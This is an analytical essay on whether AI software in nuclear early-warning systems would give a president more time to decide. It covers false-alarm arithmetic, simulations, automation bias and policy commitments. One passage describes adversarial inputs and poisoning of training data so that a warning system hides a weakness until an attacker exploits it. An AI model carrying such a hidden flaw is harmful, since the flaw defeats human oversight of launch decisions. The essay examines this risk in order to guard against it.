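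If confirmation takes 4 minutes, skipping it gives the president 16 minutes instead of 12 to consider a warning, but an unconfirmed warning is almost certainly false, while a confirmed one is probably real. Officers could instead tell the president at once and continue the radar check during deliberation. That would preserve the full 16 minutes, but the president would hear about more than 90 times as many alarms. It would also be dangerous if the officers on the line pressed for a decision before the radar check was finished.

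The 91 percent depends on the two sensors making independent errors. Suppose that some faults affect both, perhaps because both send their data through the same software:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms caused by a fault that also affects the second | Real attacks confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Chance that a confirmed warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 110 | 47% |
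| 1 in 10 | 98 | 1,009 | 9% |
| All | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

If even one in a hundred false alarms comes from a fault that affects both sensors, a warning confirmed by the second sensor is more likely to be false than real. If all of them do, the screen still shows two sensors in agreement, but the second provides no check on the first.

The dual phenomenology rule guards against outside events that fool one kind of sensor. It does not protect against errors that enter after the sensors, such as those from the test data and the faulty chip. In 1980, a separate route from the sensors to the command posts exposed the chip's error. Replacing the separate routes with one fast program that combines all the data could save time but remove the protection they provide, even though the system would still follow the two-sensor rule.

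The starting chance of an attack matters too. If a crisis raises it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a report from a single sensor is real about half the time, and a report confirmed by an independent sensor is real 99.9 percent of the time. Analysts therefore have reason to consider the international situation, as they already do. But an officer who wrongly believes that war is close will find a false alarm more convincing.

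### Whether AI would catch errors sooner

Mineiro thinks computers are best at finding departures from an expected pattern, and two of the three clues in June 1980 were of this kind. The numbers followed no sensible sequence and differed between command posts, and a program could notice both within seconds. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned the speakers in the CSIS debate, suggested that the long history of human mistakes with nuclear weapons was a reason to add automated safeguards. Scharre accepted that simple safeguards could help, but he objected to systems so complicated that their operators do not understand how they might fail.

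Scharre's main argument was that engineers lack real-world data for training and testing a nuclear warning system. They can train and test a self-driving car on real roads, and even then it has accidents while it improves. There has never been a nuclear war to learn from, and nobody can tolerate accidents along the way. A warning system might therefore work well in peacetime, earn its operators' trust, and fail in its first real crisis. Horowitz likewise points out that developers would have to train an attack-detecting algorithm on simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely.

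Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, and they too train on simulations, so this argument against relying on AI holds only if people cope better with surprises. Scharre said in January 2025 that AI systems were "terrible at adapting to novelty", and that a machine in Petrov's place would have done what it was trained to do. This is the part of his case that later progress is most likely to overturn. In September 2025 Shanahan still considered even the most advanced language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Both men were giving expert judgments about AI in general, and neither cited a test of a current system on missile-warning data.

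Data are also less scarce for false alarms than for attacks. Besides the conferences about possible threats, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, each prompted by a sensor detection or a change to the sensors. Developers could use records like these to train software to recognize a falling rocket body or a misleading heat source. The software would still need testing against simulated attacks, because a program that dismissed every warning would classify all 147 false threats correctly but miss a real attack.

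An adversary could also try to deceive the software. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described inputs designed to make a neural network, the kind of software behind most recent AI, misidentify false data with high confidence, and they knew of no complete solution. An attacker might instead *poison* the training data by planting misleading examples, so that the system learns the wrong patterns. Scharre warned that a poisoned system could seem normal until the attacker exploited the hidden weakness.

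Spoofing could create a false attack or make a real one look harmless. If the sensors report separately, an attacker has to fake both a heat signal and a matching radar track. If one program combines the reports, deceiving that program may be enough. As in 1980, the protection is to let officers see the sensor data by a route that bypasses the program.

For the same reason, it is safer to begin with software that compares records than with software that estimates whether an attack is under way. Comparing outgoing messages with incoming data requires no examples of nuclear war, and engineers can test the software by deliberately corrupting a message. They should test it thoroughly, because the automatic fix of June 1980 failed within three days. Similarly, Scharre thought it sensible for computers to identify a mobile missile launcher in an image, but called a system that predicted surprise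 attacks "a terrible application".

### Removing the slack between steps

Engineers call a system *tightly coupled* when one step directly triggers the next with little slack between them. Horowitz and colleagues define slack as the time, visibility and opportunity for a person to step in when something unexpected happens. Automation often removes slack because waiting is a waste of time on most days.

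In a small example from June 3, 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called the senior conference largely to end the false alarm and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack.

Shanahan worries about a larger version of this problem in networks of AI systems, where one model's mistaken output becomes the next one's input. As with the shared fault in the earlier calculation, an analyst at the end of the chain might see several systems agree without knowing that they all relied on the same error.

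Faster steps raise the risk of acting on a false alarm only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends. Suppose a false report appears at minute 2, officers have a 10 percent chance of discovering the error in each minute that follows, and faster processing lets the president's briefing end at minute 6. If the president waits until the launch deadline at minute 22, the officers have 20 minutes to find the error, and the chance that they fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the president gives the order right after the briefing, they have only 4 minutes, and the chance that they fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

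In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines before the command posts had finished comparing their data. This did little harm because the crews could shut the engines down again. If SAC's procedure had called for launching missiles as quickly, the officers who recognized the false alarm within minutes would have been too late to stop the launch.

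## How people decide with more or fewer minutes

In that example, each extra minute helps because officers keep looking for the error. The arguments for and against faster processing both assume that more time also helps the president make a better decision. Only a few experiments bear on this assumption, and the most realistic ones did not compare different amounts of time.

### Twelve minutes in a virtual situation room

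Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist by training who works at a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. They collected data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

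Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, described playing the president for the Guardian. A siren went off, and an officer led him from the Oval Office to an underground situation room. He learned that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at the American silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. A general told him to watch a clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds, close to the 12 minutes in the illustrative budget. If it reached zero before he decided, the country would lose all its silo missiles.

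An aide then laid out three options, none of which was to wait. The smallest was an attack on Russian silos and major submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million people. The largest also targeted Russia's leaders and war industries and would kill 30 to 45 million.

Kütt told Borger that most participants so far had chosen an option that escalated the conflict and that very few had decided not to respond. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds launched, even though participants heard that the alarm might be false. The two accounts may cover different groups of participants. They may also classify some decisions differently, since a participant can order retaliation that begins only after the first warheads land.

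Borger chose that kind of delayed retaliation. It took him a few minutes to remember that, as commander-in-chief, he could have the siren turned off, and by then he may have missed part of the briefing. He asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and his aides said nobody could be sure. His national security adviser, who had been stuck in traffic, recalled a recent report of an attack on the early-warning network. After making his decision, Borger froze for the last few minutes because he could think of nothing else to do. Weiner said some participants seemed to pick an option just to end the experience.

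Four more minutes probably wouldn't have helped Borger much, or the participants who wanted it to be over. A quieter room, an adviser present from the start, or a better answer about the cyberattack might have helped more. In a 2025 lecture summarized by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner concluded that emotion and intuition played the largest part in these decisions, and that people may form their preferences on the spot.

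The simulation does not show that the short deadline caused so many people to launch, because none of the published accounts compares a shorter countdown with a longer one. Participants were also under pressure from a general and an aide, had no written option to wait, and knew that nobody would die. The project also had a political purpose. Its main backer, Global Zero, campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner said she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed, for release in December 2025, so that other researchers can examine what participants did.

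### Experiments that do vary the time limit

Economists have varied time limits directly, but usually with limits of seconds and small sums of money. Kirchler and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, gave more than 1,700 people in three countries a series of financial gambles. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait at least 7 or 20 seconds. Time pressure made people more cautious about possible gains and more willing to gamble when they faced losses. But Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, found that time pressure made people more cautious about losses and had no effect on choices about gains.

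The disagreement about losses matters because a president under attack has only losses to choose from. Even if the economists agreed, their result would be hard to apply to a launch, because the same shift in attitude to risk could push two presidents in opposite directions. A president who believes the warning may see waiting as the certain loss of the silos and launching as the gamble, while one who suspects a false alarm may see launching as certain catastrophe and waiting as the gamble.

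Strategic games give clearer evidence that more time helps. *Time Is Money* (Kocher and Sutter, 2006) used a guessing game in which each player's best number depends on what the others choose. Players with more time earned more and settled sooner on the numbers that game theory predicts. Unlike a president deciding whether to launch, the players could learn from earlier rounds, and their decisions could be judged against a correct answer.

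Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that people rely mostly on fast, intuitive reactions, which may be the worst way to make decisions with such high stakes. That seems right as a warning against haste, but intuition does not always lead to aggression. Chatham House researchers point out that bias does not necessarily make people escalate, and that human judgment has often averted disaster in near misses. Petrov, for example, made the right decision within minutes, partly on instinct.

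### How the list of options affects the choice

The options listed for a president might also affect the decision. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by Weiner and her colleagues. Some respondents could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls. Others had the same choices plus an option not to launch, and more of them declined to launch. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that such people want to refuse but do not think of it when the option isn't listed.

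Adding an option can also make a strike more likely. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and others asked Americans about a nuclear attack on Iran that would save American troops. Some people refused a strike when the only other choice was to do nothing, but accepted one that would kill 100,000 civilians when the choices also included one that would kill 2 million. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect.

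Both surveys were of ordinary Americans, and neither tested whether more time would weaken the effect. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente summarized the main result of Weiner's study in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, when the study was still an unpublished manuscript. They wrote that most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it, when the list of options doesn't include choosing not to launch.

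The result matters for any software that prepares a president's options, as General Cotton hoped AI would. If the software presents the options a minute sooner but leaves out waiting, the omission could easily affect the decision more than the extra minute does. Borger thought of waiting without being prompted, but he was a journalist who covered security and knew the history of false alarms.

### Cabinets with hours to talk

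Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave players much more time in the crisis games they ran for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute. The teams played two scenarios in about three hours. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbor took over a border region. In the second, the neighbor invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

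Some teams learned that they could use a cyberattack to stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbor could do this to them. The rest learned both of these things or neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
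|---|---|---|
| It can disable the neighbor's command system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbor can disable its command system | 28% | None |
| Neither side can | 28% | None |

The difference between this 9 percent and the two-thirds who launched in the Nuclear Biscuit can't be put down to time alone. Schneider's teams had no missiles flying towards them, so they had much less reason to fire. They also decided as groups, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use the nuclear arsenal. An American president's advisers can't overrule a launch order, however long they have to object.

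The players' use of cyberattacks is more worrying for anyone hoping to gain time. One team that could disable the neighbor's command system, and feared its own could be disabled, planned a cyberattack "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack". If it had worked, the neighbor's leaders would suddenly have been unable to send orders and might have mistaken the cyberattack for the start of a first strike. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams in the first row of the table used their cyberattack.

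Many teams with a vulnerable command system decided to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders". Another told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen's article for The Atlantic, Schneider said that players in many games had wanted to automate launch completely. They rarely explained how the system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis was over. Schneider saw this as "wishful thinking" by people who did not understand how uncertain the algorithms themselves would be.

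The players in the published sample were a more mixed group than the former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers Andersen describes. More than half were senior professionals, but 18 percent were students or at entry level, and only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues did not vary how long teams had to decide.

These players turned to automation because they feared their orders would not get through. More time to deliberate would not have removed that fear, but a more reliable communication link might have. This supports the case for spending on making NC3 more resilient and suggests that a leader who doubts the command system may give up control even with hours left to think.

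### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A faster system would also change where the president's information comes from. When software does the analysts' four minutes of work, the president or an officer has to decide how much to trust it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this kind of trust among 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this automation bias leveled off among people who knew a lot. Many political leaders presumably belong in the middle group. However, the task was far simpler than judging a missile warning, and wrong answers had no real consequences.

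By contrast, experts playing a nuclear crisis in a table-top exercise discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023). The stakes may explain the difference, or the players may have been wary because the exercise was about the risks of AI.

A president who distrusts the software may ask analysts to repeat its work, which would use up some of the time it saved. If they take four minutes, the deliberation time falls back to 12 minutes. The president does gain a second opinion, provided the analysts work from the sensor data and not from the software's conclusion.

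Trusting software too much can do more harm, as two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest. In March, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile heading straight for the battery, and the jet did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

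The Patriot crew's mistaken shooting down of the Tornado is the best real example of how a little more time might have saved lives. It also shows that more time may not be enough, since people must use it to doubt the machine. A president with submarines at sea can wait much longer than the crew could. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and a real one could have killed them if they had waited.

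Trust could cancel the benefit of the extra minutes. Suppose, as in the earlier false-alarm example, that the president and advisers have a 10 percent chance of finding the error in each minute they spend questioning a false warning. With 12 minutes, the chance that they fail is

0.9¹² = 0.28

With 16 minutes it falls to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent. Now suppose the software's confident verdict makes them question the warning less, so their chance of finding the error drops to 5 percent a minute:

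0.95¹⁶ = 0.44

They have a third more time than before but are much more likely to miss the error. If the software reduces their chance of finding the error each minute by more than about a quarter, to below about 7.6 percent, the president would be better off with the slower system and 12 minutes.

### Separating the extra minutes from the machine

None of these experiments varied both the speed of the machine's steps and the time left to the human, so none can show whether real decision-makers would fall above or below that break-even point. Two other projects studied related questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used wargames to study crisis decisions by players with at least ten years of national security experience, but it varied how much the players knew. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a workshop that simulated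 a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Its purpose was to examine how human and machine biases interact, not to measure the value of an extra minute.

The missing experiment would need four groups:

| | 12 minutes to decide | 16 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts assess the warning** | The existing system | The existing system with a longer warning window |
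| **Software assesses the warning** | Faster software whose savings go elsewhere | Faster software whose savings go to the president |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of the extra minutes, and comparing the two rows would show the effect of the software. Officials who say that a faster system gives leaders more time are promising that the group with software and more time (bottom right) will decide better than the group with an analyst and less time (top left). That could be false even if extra time helps both groups that get it, because people may check the software's assessment less carefully than an analyst's.

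Each group would have to face both real attacks and false alarms, since otherwise a participant who dismissed every warning would seem to have perfect judgment. The researchers should record separately whether participants believed the warning and whether they launched, because a president can correctly believe that missiles are coming and still have good reason to wait.

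## Keeping the saved minutes for deliberation

Saving time is only one of four ways to relieve the pressure on a president that Chambers and colleagues examined in their 2019 study for Congress. They treated relief as a means to better decisions, not as a goal in itself. The illustrative budget gives the president 12 minutes to decide, and each approach would affect those minutes differently:

| Way of relieving the pressure | Example | Effect on the 12 minutes |
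|---|---|---|
| Give the president more time | Notice an adversary's preparations before any launch | Adds to them |
| Make better use of the time | Rehearse advisers in advance | Gets more done in them |
| Reduce the need to decide quickly | Make forces and command links more likely to survive an attack | Makes it less costly to let them run out |
| Remove the option of deciding quickly | Take missiles off alert | Abolishes the deadline |

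Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 people who had worked on nuclear policy or operations or had advised presidents, including retired heads of Strategic Command. They refined the resulting ideas in a workshop and tried them out in two table-top exercises. They judged each idea by how much pressure it would relieve, how it would affect other policy aims, and whether it was affordable. They acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective. The published study does not report how many minutes any idea gained in the exercises.

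Chambers and colleagues expected that preparing people would bring the most benefit for the least money. Most of the advisers a president would call have had very little exposure to nuclear decisions. The researchers suggested annual exercises for these advisers, with a former elected official standing in for a president who could not attend. They warned that an official who had attended only one exercise might rely on it too heavily in a real crisis. They also proposed a "nuclear crisis compendium", a handbook describing how each nuclear-armed adversary might escalate, which decisions could arise and what information each decision would require.

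Their other priorities were a command system that can survive an attack, plans for making more of the force survivable in a crisis, and better intelligence before a launch and after an explosion. They thought such intelligence could provide more decision time than upgrades to the existing warning sensors, and that many of those upgrades would be costly and add little. This view weakens the case for faster warning systems in general, but software that processes existing data may cost much less than a new satellite, so the comparison does not settle whether the software is worth buying.

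### The case for keeping prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues rejected the last row of the table, mainly because the possibility of a prompt launch helps deter an attack. That possibility also makes the American response harder to predict.

Chambers and colleagues also objected to *de-alerting*, which means physically changing weapons so that crews cannot launch them for hours or days. They argued that in a crisis each side would want to put its weapons back on alert, and Moscow might have a reason to strike before the Americans had finished. Crews would also get less practice and might make more mistakes when the weapons went back on alert. They found de-alerting more attractive if Russia did it too, but noted that Russia relies heavily on land-based missiles and had shown little interest.

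These practical objections do not apply to a president who plans to wait. The missiles can stay on alert, with trained crews, under a policy of not launching them on warning alone, so nobody has to rush to restore their readiness.

The deterrence objection applies, but the study itself weakens it. Chambers and colleagues wrote that Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large part of the American nuclear force unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines. A Russian planner who knew that the silo missiles would not launch early would therefore still expect devastating retaliation. The silos also force an attacker to aim at hundreds of separate targets, whether or not the missiles launch before impact. Prompt launch may add something to deterrence, but probably not much while the submarines can hide.

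That condition may not last. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said the United States could not count on hiding submarines for even the next five to ten years, because AI is so good at picking faint signals out of noise. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, did not think submarines would become easy to find soon. But he thought even a 10 percent increase in the risk to them might change how the country deploys its forces.

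### Waiting for the attack, or ordering a response that can be canceled

Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, argued for removing both launch on warning and first use from the president's options. He wanted a command system that could keep working after an attack, so that the country could depend on retaliating later. This policy of always riding out an attack would end the launch deadline, but it would also commit the president to losing whatever silo missiles the attack destroyed.

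James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a compromise he called "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). A president unsure about a warning could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that had taken off at once and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and the president died. A president who was certain of the attack could still launch immediately.

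Winnefeld wanted to prevent two disasters: a launch in response to a false alarm, and a failure to respond to a real attack because the president was unsure. He had watched many exercises and thought uncertainty was very likely in the vital minutes. Enemies would have to know about the option for it to deter them. He disagreed that bombers already provide the option, because they carry only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive.

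The proposal answers much of the deterrence objection, since an attacker could not rely on killing the president to prevent retaliation, or on the missiles staying in their silos. One drawback is that forces holding a delayed order would attack if they heard nothing, whereas under Fail Safe a bomber crew that heard nothing turned back.

Whether the delayed order reduces the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often presidents would use it and how reliably they could cancel it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president facing a false alarm has a 10 percent chance of launching immediately under the present system. A delayed order feels safer, so suppose that with this option the president never launches immediately but has a 50 percent chance of ordering a delayed response. If *c* is the chance that a cancellation fails, the delayed order is safer when

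0.5*c* < 0.1, which means *c* < 0.2

If cancellation fails 1 time in 100, the chance of a mistaken launch falls from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. Winnefeld considered such a failure extremely unlikely, because it would require a false warning, an order to launch, and the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor available. That judgment is reasonable in peacetime, but the chance that cancellation fails, *c*, could be much higher in a war that had already damaged communications.

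Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, applied Winnefeld's idea to warning systems that use machine learning. They recognized that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly across several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications. They replied that other links would probably still work, since no nuclear attack would have destroyed them. They went further than Winnefeld, arguing that decide under attack should replace launch under attack because having the option of a prompt launch creates pressure to use it. To show that the country could wait, they cited simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike.

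Either kind of waiting offers far more time than faster software could:

| Change | Time until the president's choice is irreversible | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | Current procedures |
| Software removes 4 minutes of processing | Up to 16 minutes | Whether the saving reaches the president |
| Delayed response | A few hours | Surviving forces and a working way to cancel |
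| Ride-out | Hours or days | Surviving forces, leaders and command links |

A three-hour delay is 45 times as long as the 4 minutes the software saves. It also leaves time to find out whether anything has exploded.

Giving leaders extra hours to decide costs money. The Obama administration considered putting intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers to increase decision time, but chose to replace the existing silo missiles instead. Chambers and colleagues thought a mobile missile would be expensive and politically difficult, though they wanted designers to keep the possibility open. Command links that can keep working for a long time after a nuclear attack are also expensive.

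Reform may not come soon either. Dumbacher considers changes to American retaliation policy unlikely, and limits on a president's power to strike first more plausible. If the launch deadline remains, how officials use the few minutes that software can save matters a great deal.

### Protecting the minutes that software saves

The most important safeguard is a confirmation step that nobody can remove to make the software faster. The system could label every warning as unconfirmed until a second sensor's report arrived by a separate route. Blocking unconfirmed warnings would be riskier, because an attacker might have destroyed the radars needed to confirm them. Officers could still tell the president about an unconfirmed warning, but they would have to say that it was unconfirmed.

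If software finishes the briefing four minutes sooner, staff on the call can also ask for a decision four minutes sooner, leaving the president no extra time to deliberate. Chambers and colleagues wrote that conferences should not pressure a president to decide. One way to apply this would be to show the launch deadline on a clock and instruct staff not to request an answer until shortly before it. In the illustrative budget, that might mean minute 20. The president could still decide earlier, since no procedure can make a president with sole authority use all the available time.

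Officials could reserve the first saved minutes for reaching another adviser. In Borger's Nuclear Biscuit session, the adviser who knew of a recent attack on the warning network arrived late.

Timed exercises would show whether such rules worked. Observers should record how long the president spent questioning the warning, consulting advisers, waiting for answers and listening to requests for a decision. If a tool saves four minutes and the president decides four minutes sooner, the tool has only sped up the launch. It comes close to doing what its supporters promised if the president instead spends three of those minutes with the defense secretary. Shanahan warns that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, so even good results would not prove that a tool was safe.

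He also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces new text or images, in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. A president with 12 minutes cannot investigate where a sentence in the briefing came from, so somebody has to record that beforehand.

### No agreed way to judge a proposal

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 specialists from government, research institutes and elsewhere to discuss AI in nuclear command. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, paid for the workshop. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI there, or for comparing AI with other ways of achieving the same result, such as a change in doctrine.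 The meeting was unclassified, so a secret process may exist, but some participants worked in the executive branch and Congress.

Some participants in the discussion wanted AI to give leaders longer to decide, but others feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and leave leaders with less time. The report recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler technology and organizational changes before adopting it.

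The participants generally saw less risk where people could check the software's output without time pressure. They placed early warning among the lower-risk uses, at least for older, rule-based software that combines streams of data. That ranking seems to understate the risk for any system that informs a launch decision, since one faulty chip caused false warnings of a missile attack in 1980.

### One proposal, tested step by step

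Suppose a contractor offers software that classifies missile launches from satellite data in half a minute, while analysts need three minutes. The software also matches the radar track with the satellite report in half a minute instead of one. The contractor says it saves three minutes in total.

The satellites report at minute 2 of the illustrative budget, and the missile comes into the radar's view at minute 5. Calling the advisers takes 2 minutes and briefing the president takes another 2. The launch deadline stays at minute 22. The president's deliberation time depends on when officers start calling the advisers:

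| | Calls begin after radar confirmation | Calls begin once the launch is classified |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts classify the launch** | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |
| **Software classifies the launch** | 12½ minutes | 14½ minutes |

Under the existing procedure, the president gains only half a minute of the contractor's three, because everyone still waits for the radar. If officers also call the advisers as soon as the launch is classified, the president gains 2½ minutes. But officers could already gain one of those minutes by calling earlier without the software, so the software itself contributes 1½ minutes.

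If advisers were called earlier, they would join calls about launches that the radar then failed to confirm, and they might start to ignore such calls. With the same timings, even the best combination would be too slow for a 15-minute submarine attack, because the briefing would end half a minute after the launch deadline.

A rival could cancel the time the software saves by shortening the warning window by 1½ minutes. It would have little reason to do so just because American officers recognized its missiles sooner, but more if it suspected that the software also searched for mobile launchers or that a classification could trigger a launch. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried about this kind of worst-case assumption. Keeping the classifier separate from targeting and launch systems would reduce the danger, although the rival might not believe they were separate.

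The software should also leave the existing checks in place. Falcone and colleagues imagined a U.S. Space Force base in 2028 where new software had cut the operator off from the raw sensor data, so the operator could no longer test a warning in the old way. They also explained that operators might trust such a system too much, because attacks are so rare that a system correctly reporting "no attack" every day would seem more accurate than it was. A system trained mostly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might also misclassify a new North Korean one.

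The buyer should therefore test the software on types of missile that the developers left out of its training data, and require access to the raw data. An analyst can check the raw data without reducing the president's time to decide. If the analyst spends a minute on it before the calls begin, the calls end at minute 5½, just as the radar match is ready, and the president still has 14½ minutes.

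The wording on the screen needs testing too. In a background paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists contrasted a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same observation, but officers might treat the red one as much more urgent.

Finally, the software's value depends on how the president and advisers use the 14½ minutes. If staff ask for a decision as soon as the briefing ends, its main effect is to make an early launch possible. The purchase may be worthwhile if exercises show the president using the time to question the warning. On these figures, it would be sensible to try calling advisers earlier first, because that costs little, and then to buy the software if it handles unfamiliar missiles well.

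### What the current rules restrict

American policy already requires humans to be involved in nuclear decisions. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. According to ChinaTalk, McGuire had suggested a pledge on nuclear decisions in 2021, and defense officials found it strange that anyone would think it necessary. Vaddi said a Pentagon spokesperson had more recently confirmed that a human must still be part of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

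The word "informing" makes the promise broader than a ban on automated launch. Software that sent the president an attack assessment no analyst had seen would appear to violate the promise. But it sets no minimum time for the analyst to check the assessment or for the president to consider it.

When they met in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the statement nonbinding. Vaddi, who had worked in the administration that negotiated it, said "I wouldn't call it an agreement" and explained that the two governments had only put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The statement was also much narrower than the 2022 promise, and a leader who had only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would still satisfy it.

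In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Vaddi reads this as covering the commanders who execute an order as well as the president. The policy could stop a contractor from saving time by removing a crew's authentication check. It does not prevent the crew from doing the check faster, and it does not protect the president's time to deliberate. Vaddi said Congress also encouraged the use of AI for decision support, such as combining sensor and intelligence data.

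The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution about nuclear command systems, calls for "human control and oversight" until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by a vote of 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

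According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 to 5 in November 2025, and the nuclear one by 115 to 8. Washington, London and Paris had already promised human control in their own words, so votes against the nuclear resolution are not necessarily votes against human control. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the nuclear resolution has no support from the governments whose systems it concerns. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls it a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

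Some governments have avoided the subject of human control over nuclear decisions, even in nonbinding texts. Shanahan reports that an early draft of an American-sponsored declaration on responsible military AI included such control. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

These rules concern who must take part in a decision, and none limits how quickly it can be made. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which sets no such limit, but they could use it to discuss one. Each could promise, for example, that its leader would never launch on a warning from a single kind of sensor. Verifying the promise would be difficult, because both countries keep their command systems secret. Even so, the promise would rule out a dangerous way of saving time that the 2024 statement permits.
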